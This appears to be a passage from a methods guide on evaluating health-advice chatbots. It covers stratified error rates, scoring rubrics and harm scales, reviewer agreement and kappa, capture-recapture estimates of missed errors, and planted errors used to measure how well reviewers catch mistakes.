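overall error rate = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

Here *w* is a stratum's share of real traffic and *e* is the error rate reviewers found in that stratum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting for language models' failure rates. Suppose reviewers find ten errors among the emergencies and two among the routine questions.

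| Stratum | Share of traffic | Answers reviewed | Errors | Error rate | Share × error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 2% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.20% |
| Routine questions | 98% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1.96% |
| Together | 100% | 200 | 12 | 6% (raw) | 2.16% (weighted) |

The raw error rate of 6% is nearly three times the weighted estimate of 2.16% for all traffic, because half the sample came from emergency questions, which make up only 2% of traffic. But publishing only the weighted rate would hide the more important finding that one in ten emergency answers was wrong. Even if half of the emergency answers were wrong, the weighted rate would rise only to 2.96%. The team therefore needs to report the rate for each stratum beside the total.

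The weights can also be uncertain, since before release the team has to estimate traffic shares from a similar service. Errors in those estimates matter little in this example, where a true emergency share of 5% would give an overall error rate of 2.4%, but they matter more when error rates differ widely between strata. If voice messages are a third of traffic and the pilot contained none, weighting can't correct for their absence because the team has no error rate for them.

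A team must sort the questions into strata before the clinicians read them. If it sorts them with the chatbot's own emergency check, the emergencies that the check misses go into the routine stratum, where clinicians review only a small fraction of the questions. The team can reduce this problem by sorting with a separate and deliberately broad list of symptoms, or with facts it already has, such as language, script or whether the patient has a high-risk pregnancy. Stratification can also save clinicians' time. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to strata where an automated judge predicts human ratings well.

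### Noora Health's triage prompt

Noora Health, a non-profit that works with hospitals in nine Indian states, reported much less reassuring results from a second test set than from the first. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about mothers and newborns. A language model flags messages that may be emergencies. The model does not reply to patients, so it corresponds only to the emergency check in a chatbot.

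*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a first version that was a prompt with a list of danger signs. It gave promising results on an initial test set, and Noora Health put it into use. The paper does not report the test set's size, its makeup or the score. The team had tuned the prompt to avoid missing emergencies, and once it was in use, the complaint was that it raised too many false alarms.

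The team later assembled 769 real messages in seven languages, including 251 emergencies. Two in-house clinicians independently labelled each message using the same patient information the software had. They agreed on 83% of the messages, and the senior clinician's label was used for the rest. The set could not be much larger because the clinicians had little spare time and Noora Health's agreements with government partners forbid sending patient data to commercial labelling firms.

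The messages came in two batches. The team stratified the first by type of care, such as pregnancy or newborn care, and split it between a validation set, used to adjust prompts, and a test set, held out from those adjustments. The whole second batch went into the test set. The validation set had 342 messages and the test set had 427, of which 147 were emergencies.

On those 427 messages the original prompt had a recall of 0.565. It missed about 64 of the 147 emergencies.

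Its replacement, TRACE, splits the task in two. After a message is translated into English, a language model picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, using a vocabulary in which clinicians matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Ordinary software then applies the clinicians' rules, which initially numbered 231. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency when it occurs with a fever, but not on its own. The team also tried putting the same rules into the original prompt. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

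| Version | Recall | Emergencies missed (of 147) | Precision | False alarms (of 280 routine messages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt with danger signs | 0.565 | 64 | 0.654 | 44 |
| Same prompt with clinicians' rules | 0.837 | 24 | 0.586 | 87 |
| TRACE | 0.810 | 28 | 0.620 | 73 |

The improvement came from the rules, since the prompt that contained them did about as well as TRACE. Jagga and colleagues chose TRACE because clinicians can trace a mistake to one step and change a rule themselves. In one validation case, TRACE missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the rule covered only patients enrolled as high-risk.

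Some of the gain may come from how the team made the test. The organisation's clinical team both wrote the rules and supplied the labels, following its own protocol, so software that applies those rules has an advantage over a model using general medical knowledge. That advantage is reasonable if the protocol is right, but the test can't show whether it is. Outsiders don't know what was in the first test set, so they can't tell whether it was too easy, too small or unlike the real messages.

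TRACE went live in June 2026. It has since sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, and clinicians have added 48 rules. The live figures do not match the test results well. By the clinicians' labels, 38% of TRACE's flags in the test were false, more than twice the rate that nurses reported. TRACE also flagged 26% of the routine messages in the test. If routine messages in live traffic were similar, it would have flagged at least 26% of all messages, but it flagged 18.7%. The test messages were probably harder than ordinary traffic, unless the new rules have greatly changed the software's behaviour. If the test messages were harder, the original prompt's recall in daily use may have been better than 0.565.

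Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before. This is weak evidence, because a missed emergency is counted only if a busy nurse recognises it and corrects the label, rather than just sending the patient to hospital. Jagga and colleagues treat nurses' labels as unreliable, since nurses under time pressure can make errors or depart from the protocol. It is also puzzling that the team reports only that misses did not rise, because they would have fallen by more than half if recall had improved in use as much as it did in the test.

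Clinicians could estimate the number of misses directly by reading a random sample of the 123,886 messages that TRACE did not flag. Jagga and colleagues report no such review. They are setting up checks on the accuracy of nurses' corrections, but those checks would not find an emergency that a nurse also overlooked.

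## Scoring an answer: panels, rubrics and pass marks

Reviewers can judge a chatbot's answer against their own knowledge, another expert's reference answer, or the passages that the search found. The same answer can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of standard can change the result.

### Three ways to judge one answer

Suppose an ASHA asks how much iron syrup to give a one-year-old. An old manual in the knowledge base recommends 1 ml every day, but the guideline has since changed to 1 ml twice a week. The chatbot finds the manual and answers, "Give 1 ml every day."

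| Method | What the reviewer compares the answer with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Knowledge of the current guideline | Wrong |
| Direct rating | Training from the years of the old manual | Right |
| Reference answer | "1 ml twice a week" | Wrong |
| Reference answer | "1 ml, measured with the dropper" | None on how often to give it |
| Passage check | The old manual | Supported |

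Direct rating is the quickest method, and it lets a reviewer object to anything in the answer, including points nobody anticipated, but its quality is limited by what the reviewer knows at the time. Reference answers take longer because an expert has to write one for every question, but an expert who writes the reference before seeing the chatbot's answer can't be swayed by a fluent mistake. A short reference, as in ASHABot's review, leaves much of the chatbot's answer unjudged.

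In a passage check, the reviewer splits the answer into separate claims and looks for each one in the retrieved text. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, uses a strict version. Its instructions for finding unsupported statements forbid the use of clinical knowledge and treat the source document as the only truth. That suits a summary, which is meant to reflect the note, but the outdated dose in the ASHA example would pass under the same rule. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* avoids this problem by listing false or outdated medical facts separately from distortions of the text that the model received.

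A direct rating and a passage check together help the team find the fault. If an answer is wrong but supported, the document needs correcting. If it is wrong and unsupported, the fault is more likely in the search or in how the model wrote the answer. If it is right but unsupported, that suggests a gap in the documents that the model happened to fill correctly.

Few evaluations check answers in detail. Of the 157 health studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 17 checked individual claims against the evidence and 12 checked whether the cited sources were correct. Only nine tested how a system handles conflicting evidence, such as an old manual and its replacement.

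### A worked rubric

A rubric is a written guide to scoring. It usually has several dimensions, because an accurate answer can still be incomprehensible, or useless in a village without a pharmacy. The example rubric below uses a score of 0 to 2 for each dimension.

| Dimension | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Agrees with the current guideline | Imprecise, but the advice is still right | Contradicts the guideline |
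| Completeness | Includes everything the user needs to act | Omits a useful detail | Omits something that changes what the user should do |
| Support in sources | Passages back every claim | Passages back only the main advice | No passage backs the main advice |
| Clarity | The user would understand it at once | The user would need to reread it or ask | The user would probably misunderstand it |
| Local fit | The user can follow the advice with local medicines and services | The user can follow part of it | The user can't follow it |
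| Escalation | Sends the user to the right care in time, or rightly doesn't | Vague about how soon, or refers needlessly | Misses a need for urgent care |

The reviewer then gives a separate harm score for the worst that could plausibly happen if the user followed the answer.

| Harm score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Inconvenience or brief worry |
| 2 | Minor illness or injury that soon passes |
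| 3 | Significant harm, such as an illness that needs hospital treatment |
| 4 | Permanent injury or death |

A score of 3 or 4 marks a serious error, and a missed emergency always gets at least a 3.

The outdated iron answer gets 0 for correctness but could get full marks for everything else, for a total of 10 out of 12. A clinician might score its harm at 1 or 2, since the daily dose was once the official advice. If the ASHA then adds that the child has already drunk half the bottle, the chatbot might reply with the correct current dose and a reminder to store the syrup out of reach. Each statement in that reply is true, supported, clear and practical, so it still totals 8 out of 12 despite getting 0 for both completeness and escalation. Its harm score is 4, because an iron overdose can kill a small child. The two totals differ by only 2 points, which is why the harm score has to be kept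 separate from the total.

Published harm scales differ in what reviewers have to estimate. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) uses a single scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) gave doctors pairs of summaries in which one was less complete or correct. It asked how bad the harm could be if staff used the worse summary instead of the better one (none; mild or moderate; severe or death), and how likely that harm was (low, medium or high). Separating the questions is sensible because a single scale has no obvious place for a harm that would be catastrophic but is unlikely.

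### Severity classes from clinical notes

The most detailed example of severity scoring is in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues at Tortus AI, a company developing software that writes doctors' notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and looked for relevant statements that the note had left out. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

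The doctors found hallucinations (unsupported statements) in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. A hallucination was therefore much more likely than an omission to be major. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a team that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the same two classes at a Japanese hospital and rated 10 of 19 hallucinations as major.

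Asgari and colleagues then placed major errors in five classes of harm, adapted from the rules for medical devices: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. The class depends partly on how many patients an error could affect, so the death of one patient is major and the deaths of several are catastrophic. This distinction matters more for a chatbot than for notes, because an error in a note usually endangers one patient, while a wrong dose in a knowledge base can reach everyone who asks about the drug.

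Their scale for likelihood transfers less well. Its lowest category, described as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility, covers errors that occur less than 1% of the time. A dangerous error in one of every 200 answers would fall into that category, but a chatbot that answered 50,000 questions a month would make 250 such errors in that time.

### Who should score

When Maw and colleagues tested the social-needs chatbot, a nurse practitioner, a social worker and a physician scored the same 27 conversations. They used the Patient-Facing Healthcare Chatbot Evaluation Rubric, which has ten criteria that a rater marks as met or not met, with space for a reason. The table gives the share of conversations in which each rater marked a criterion as met.

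| Criterion | Nurse practitioner | Social worker | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and harm prevention | 56% | 59% | 93% |
| Enough information to plan care | 44% | 44% | 89% |
| Covered the relevant social needs | 41% | 37% | 74% |
| Clear and respectful communication | 100% | 100% | 96% |

If the physician had been the only rater, the chatbot would have looked safe. The study had only one rater from each profession, so it's impossible to separate professional differences from personal ones. The safety marks were low partly because the raters expected the chatbot to handle a crisis differently from how it had been instructed to. Maw and colleagues renamed the safety criterion "Recognition of human physical and mental health emergencies", because a chatbot can be polite and still mishandle an emergency. They don't regard the rubric as validated, but their experience shows why a rubric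 should state what the chatbot is supposed to do before scoring begins.

Patients can judge some things better than clinicians can. In *Evaluating a retrieval-augmented pregnancy chatbot*, Valan and Venugopal (2025) had 119 women and 29 doctors in India rate the same answers from DIAN, a chatbot that uses the British health service's pregnancy guide. The team collected common concerns in interviews and wrote 50 questions, which doctors checked. After training on sample answers, both groups rated comprehensibility, accuracy and readability on a four-point scale from "insufficient" to "very good".

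Women rated the answers about care after birth higher than doctors did for comprehensibility and accuracy, while doctors rated them higher for readability. The abstract presents these differences as findings, but the study made 12 comparisons between the groups, and with that many, some differences will appear by chance. The paper's corrected *p*-values for the three differences are 0.144, 0.216 and 0.096, all above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The study therefore doesn't establish that women and doctors rated the answers differently, though with only 29 doctors it could easily have missed a real difference.

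A more basic problem with the accuracy ratings is that the study excluded women with a medical background, so the women could report whether an answer seemed right but often had no way of knowing whether it was. Their ratings are more useful as a measure of trust, which matters because a wrong answer is more dangerous when patients find it convincing.

It makes sense to have the people who can judge each dimension score it. A specialist can check doses and rare complications, and a generalist or nurse may be better at spotting ordinary cases that need a referral. A local health worker knows whether the nearest clinic stocks the medicine. Patients can say in their own words what an answer tells them to do, which is a better test of clarity than asking whether they found it clear. Averaging everyone's scores into one number would let high patient satisfaction offset a doctor's objection.

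### Blinding, numbers and disputes

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*, tested a chatbot for cancer patients who look after a catheter at home. Three nurses, each with at least ten years' experience of these catheters, read three versions' answers to 43 questions. The first version was a language model with extra training on catheter care, the second added document search, and the third also added fixed decision paths, such as asking a patient with a fever for their temperature. For each question, the nurses picked the most appropriate answer. After reading all of a version's answers, they gave it a single mark out of 5 on each of eight dimensions, including accuracy and safety.

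At least two of the three nurses preferred the third version on 34 of the 43 questions (79%). This is good evidence about which version to develop further, but the best of three answers can still be unsafe. On the question of how much heparin, an anti-clotting drug, to use for flushing the catheter, each nurse chose a different version, so none won a majority. Only one of the 43 questions was about an emergency. A single safety mark for all 43 answers can't show which answer was dangerous.

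The second version averaged 1.67 out of 5 for accuracy and scored lower for overall quality than the version without document search. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hospital's leaflets were too brief and that the search supplied irrelevant passages.

The nurses didn't know which version had produced which answer, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the third version's long, back-and-forth replies could have severely compromised this blinding. A team testing a single chatbot can hide the source of the answers by mixing in some that clinicians wrote in the same format, which also provides a baseline. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, those notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions.

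Reviewers should also score without seeing one another's marks, and preferably without a stake in the result. Maw and colleagues hid each rater's scores from the others and excluded the co-founder of the company that plans to deploy the chatbot from scoring. However, all three raters belonged to the research team and had discussed the chatbot's development.

Health evaluations typically use two to four reviewers, according to Lee and colleagues. Using more reviewers per answer means covering fewer answers, since a panel with time for 300 readings can cover 300 answers once or 100 answers three times. One compromise is to have one reviewer read every answer and a second read a random portion, plus every answer the first marked as possibly serious. But the second reviewer will see only some of the errors the first missed.

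Lee and colleagues settled disagreements between reviewers by majority vote, while Asgari and colleagues sent them to a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience. Voting works well enough for clarity or tone, but it is risky for serious errors because two reviewers who overlooked a drug interaction would outvote the one who noticed it. A senior clinician should check any answer flagged for a serious error against the current guideline, and the team should keep the original scores so that the disagreement remains visible.

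### What published reviews leave out

Many papers don't give readers enough detail to judge the scoring. Zhao and colleagues found that 94 of the 157 studies they examined used human reviewers, but only 26 of those 94 reported how well the reviewers agreed. Only 45 of the 157 formally assessed safety, and they shared no common measure. Of these, 22 relied mainly on safety or harm ratings within a rubric, and ten relied mainly on clinical outcomes such as medication safety or underrating urgency.

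Two sets of guidance address such gaps. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (2025), is a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. It covers the model and its version, the prompts, how and when the researchers queried the chatbot, how they defined a good answer, and how they chose the sample size. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that includes health systems and technology companies, has a broader framework for developing and using AI in health care, which covers usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security.

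For a document-based chatbot, a report also needs the version of the knowledge base, the full rubric, the reviewers' professions and ties to the project, the rule for settling disputes, and the text of every serious error. A study could follow a reporting checklist perfectly and still describe a dangerous chatbot, but readers could then see the danger.

### Why an average pass mark misleads

Suppose reviewers read 200 answers from each of two chatbots and accept 190 from each. Both score 95% and would meet a pass mark of 90%, but the first chatbot's ten faulty answers leave out a tip about storing medicine, while the second's ten give the wrong dose. At the same error rate, over 10,000 similar questions each, the first would omit 500 storage tips and the second would give 500 wrong doses.

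Averages of real scores hide problems in the same way. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared a language model's notes with doctors' notes for handing emergency patients over to another team. The average ratings for completeness were close, at 4.00 out of 5 for the model's notes and 4.16 for the doctors', but the model's notes received a 2 in 12 of 150 ratings, compared with three of 150 for the doctors' notes.

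In the study by Maw and colleagues, scores averaged about 86% across all ten criteria and three raters, but safety averaged 69%, and less in the urgent scenarios. High marks for courtesy and lack of bias raised the overall average. ASHABot's lowest accuracy score, 85%, was similarly reported without a count of serious errors.

A team that counts only major errors must still decide which kinds to include. One of the better set-ups tested by Asgari and colleagues produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. Another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first scores better if the team counts only major hallucinations, but the second scores far better if major omissions count too.

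Giving serious errors extra weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a wrong dose loses as many points as ten ordinary faults, enough good answers about diet can still offset it in the total score, even though they don't help the patient who receives the wrong dose.

### A separate limit on serious errors

A team can avoid this trade-off by requiring the chatbot to meet two conditions. It might require full marks for correctness on 90% of answers and allow no more than one serious error in 200, with none among the emergency questions. The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but the team should fix them before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the chatbot achieved. Meeting the error limit in a sample doesn't prove that the true rate is equally low, but exceeding it is a clear reason to stop and find the cause.

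A serious objection to very strict limits is that many people who would use these chatbots have no doctor to ask, and they continue to rely on relatives, shopkeepers or guesswork while a team spends another year removing rare errors. If a chatbot makes a serious error in one answer out of 200, and the advice people would otherwise get is seriously wrong one time in 20, delaying release exposes them to ten times as many serious errors. The ASHAs in Salumbar had some reason to share this objection, because their nurse-midwives had sometimes given them wrong information.

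The argument depends on what the chatbot replaces. It may leave an ASHA better off if she would otherwise have guessed, but worse off if she would have phoned a competent nurse. The same ASHA could be in both situations in one week. A team can account for this by setting different limits for different subjects. For example, it might release a chatbot for questions about diet and clinic schedules, but send all dose questions to a nurse or answer them with fixed text that a clinician has approved.

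A strict error limit can also reward a chatbot for answering "I don't know" to every difficult question. It will make few errors, but the person asking still has the problem. The team should therefore publish the share of questions the chatbot answered alongside its serious-error rate, and count an "I don't know" in reply to an emergency as a serious error if it doesn't direct the user to urgent care.

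To know whether a limit is too strict, someone would have to collect the advice people now get from nurses, pharmacists and neighbours, and score it with the same rubric. The published evaluations of ASHABot, the catheter chatbot and DIAN report no such comparison.

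## Reviewers who disagree and errors they miss

A limit on serious errors can only cover the errors that reviewers notice. A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of the errors in the answers they review that they notice. If a doctor fails 5 answers out of 100, the doctor may have caught all of 5 errors, or only one in ten of 50. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain that counts from a single inspector cannot distinguish these two cases, but that adding a second, independent inspector makes it possible to estimate both the number of defects and each inspector's sensitivity.

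### Agreement and kappa

Suppose two clinicians, working separately, pass or fail the same 100 answers.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| A fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 94 answers, which sounds excellent. But two people who each passed 95 answers at random, without reading any, would also agree on most of them. On average they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Kappa measures how far the reviewers get beyond that:

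κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For this table, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The observed agreement is high because both reviewers pass nearly everything. Of the eight answers that at least one reviewer failed, both failed two.

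Real doctors have about the same kappa as this imaginary pair, though their raw agreement is far below 94%. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether an AI answer met a particular criterion. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, which implies a kappa of a little under 0.4. Noora Health's two clinicians agreed on 83% of messages but had a higher kappa, 0.626, partly because a third of their messages were emergencies.

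Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are, so it is a poor way to compare reviewers across projects. Suppose two reviewers each notice 90% of bad answers and wrongly fail 5% of good ones. If half the answers are bad, they agree on 86% of them and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are bad, they agree on 90% but kappa falls to 0.23, even though both reviewers are just as accurate as before. A team should therefore publish the four counts in the table along with kappa.

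### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

The same table gives a rough estimate of how many errors nobody flagged. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Reviewer B failed five answers, and reviewer A had failed two of those five. If B's five are a fair sample of all the errors, A notices about 40% of errors. A found five in total, so there should be about 5 / 0.4 = 12.5. The general formula is

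*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number both found. Here it gives 5 × 5 / 2, or about 12 errors. The reviewers flagged eight between them, so about four more should be among the 92 answers that both passed.

With so few errors, one more or one fewer shared failure changes the estimate a lot. It would be about 8 if the reviewers had shared three of their five failures instead of two, and 25 if they had shared only one.

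The calculation assumes that every flag marks a true error. If each reviewer wrongly failed one answer that the other passed, the estimate drops to 4 × 4 / 2 = 8. Mistaken flags are common, at least when software raises them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 automated flags confirmed 284 as true hallucinations. Another 235 were the checking software's mistakes, and 87 involved a different source or a different version of the guideline. Clinicians may also disagree about which flags are right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an automated checker's flags were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa.

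For an answer to count as a match, both reviewers must also have found the same error in it. If one fails it for its dose and the other for a missing warning, counting that as a match makes the estimate too low. Gadrich and Katriel developed a method for cases where defects can't be matched, but it needs more items for the same precision. Reviewers of text can make matching possible by highlighting the words they object to or writing down what is missing.

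The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewers miss errors independently. Suppose there are about 12 errors that each reviewer had some chance of noticing, plus ten answers that repeat an outdated dose both reviewers learned in training. Neither reviewer flags those ten, so the table doesn't change and the estimate stays at 12 when the actual number is about 22. The same happens if both reviewers read only a transcript in which the software has swapped one drug name for another.

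Milder overlap also biases the estimate. When some errors are more obvious than others, both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, which increases *m* and lowers *N*. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic software experiment that tested 27 independently written versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as expected if some inputs are harder for every program. Two doctors from the same medical college are probably less independent than those programmers were. Once someone has confirmed the flags, the estimated total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

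### How much reviewers miss

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (npj Digital Medicine). They gave 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

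In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only five noticed the problem with the diabetic child's reply. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

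These doctors were clearing a simulated inbox, while a pilot reviewer has a rubric and instructions to look for faults, which probably helps. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. They logged only three errors in total across 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. Some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones, but these reviewers evidently noticed far more than a third of the planted errors.

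Nearly a quarter of the drafts in the message study were faulty. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts made the doctors less vigilant, since complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. If so, a reviewer who has just read 60 good answers from a chatbot that is right 97% of the time may be less likely than those doctors to notice the next mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those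 doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The loss on the three affected cases was probably larger, because the average includes three cases with sound advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors may never have seen the errors.

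Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, while very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

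### Specialists and trainees in Hong Kong

Senior reviewers can also be more lenient than junior ones. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models in Clinical Infectious Disease Consultations*, Chiu, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) turned 40 real hospital consultations into written scenarios and put them to four chatbots. Three specialists (averaging 19 years' experience) and three trainees (averaging five) each rated all 160 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

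Specialists were five times as likely as trainees to call an answer harmless. The paper gives the rates as 27.71% and 5.63%, but these add up to the overall share of harmless ratings, so they must be shares of all 960 ratings. Out of each group's 480 ratings, the rates are 55% for specialists and 11% for trainees.

The gap alone doesn't show who was right, because the study had no independent answer key and the trainees may have been overcautious. Chiu and colleagues say the variation reflects everyday differences in clinical judgment, but they also suspect that specialists overlooked inaccuracies. In one example, a patient had been in contact with tuberculosis and had abnormal spinal fluid. The chatbot recommended three overlapping antibiotics and failed to consider tuberculosis of the nervous system. On a scale where 5 means harmless, the trainees gave this response an average of 2.3. The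 specialists' average was 4.7, so two of the three must have given it a 5.

That answer came from a chatbot with four medical reference books as its knowledge base. The specialists' scores don't seem to be a matter of taste, but the researchers picked the examples after seeing the ratings, so we can't tell from them how often such lapses occurred. With three people in each group, a few individuals could also account for the difference. A pilot that used only senior specialists would still be risky, even if they seem the safest choice.

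### Three causes of disagreement

When two reviewers score an answer differently, one may have missed something the other noticed, such as that a dose was for adults or that the reply never mentioned a hospital. Showing each reviewer the other's comment usually resolves the disagreement, because the one who missed the fact will change their score. The original score is still useful as evidence of how well that reviewer detects errors.

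Sometimes reviewers disagree and both are right by their own standards. One doctor may advise taking iron on an empty stomach, which improves absorption, while another may advise taking it with food, which is easier on the stomach. CataractBot's doctors also gave conflicting advice. When neither view is an error, capture-recapture should leave the case out. The project has to choose one piece of advice or let the chatbot present both, and then write the decision into the rubric.

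Reviewers may also agree on the facts but have different thresholds for harm. In the Hong Kong study, specialists and trainees both thought one chatbot had recommended inappropriate drugs for an infected hand, but specialists scored the answer 3.0 and trainees scored it 2.7. Researchers and reviewers can differ much more. *RadMatch* planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the planted hallucinations insignificant.

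Such thresholds can greatly change an error count. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) started with 13,678 possible errors in 565 AI-written clinical notes. A filter for importance left 5,898, and 618 remained after review by two AI models instructed to refute whatever they could. Reviewers can reduce differences of this kind by scoring a few shared examples before they begin and discussing where "brief worry" ends and "significant harm" begins.

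Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors may not reduce disagreement much. In the HealthBench data, consistent differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in scores, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual doctors reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The Hong Kong reviewers differed more widely, perhaps because they had to judge harm in general, whereas HealthBench asked whether an answer met one specific criterion.

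The odds that reviewers disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked context as when it involved no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a team can fix it. If reviewers can't tell whether an iron dose is for a mother or her newborn, one may assume the mother and pass the answer while another assumes the newborn and fails it. Reviewers should receive whatever patient information the chatbot had, and the rubric should specify whether the chatbot should have asked for more.

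### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

A team can measure reviewers' sensitivity by planting errors in answers that clinicians have already checked carefully. It changes one thing in each answer, such as a dose, a warning or the patient's age, and mixes the altered answers with the chatbot's real ones. Reviewers know that some answers contain planted errors but not which ones. Sensitivity is the number of planted errors they catch divided by the number planted.

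If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 70%. If they also find seven real errors, the sample probably contains about 7 / 0.7 = 10. With only 20 planted errors, though, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 48% to 85%. That uncertainty alone would put the number of real errors anywhere from 8 to 15. A separate estimate for missed emergencies would require planting many more errors of that kind.

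Planted errors have to be real errors, but clinicians don't always agree on which ones are. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a panel that included doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist judged whether planted errors were meaningful. They said yes in 80.3% of 234 reviews, but the two people assigned to each item agreed on 69.2% of items, barely more than the 68% or so expected by chance with that many yes votes. A clinician who won't be a reviewer should therefore confirm each planted error against a guideline before the test.

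The results from planted errors will probably still overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. People plant the errors they can think of, which reviewers are likely to think of too, and a reviewer who expects planted errors reads more carefully than usual. The test is most useful for identifying poor reviewers. If a reviewer misses half of the blatant dose errors, there is little reason to rely on their approval of the other answers.

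### Double review, visible sources and shorter sessions

A second reviewer catches some errors the first misses, but the benefit depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers each have a one-in-four chance of noticing a missed emergency, as the doctors did with the diabetic child, and they err independently. At least one will notice it 58% of the time, but a majority will only 16% of the time, so a majority vote would usually overrule a reviewer who noticed it. Double review also works better when the reviewers tend to miss different errors, so a pharmacist and a nurse-midwife may be a better pair than two obstetricians.

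Showing the source passage beside the answer makes unsupported claims and missing qualifiers easier to spot, but reviewers can still overlook them. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI-written summaries alongside the source documents. Fox and colleagues estimate that clinicians found 50.4% of omissions this way, and call that figure an optimistic upper bound.

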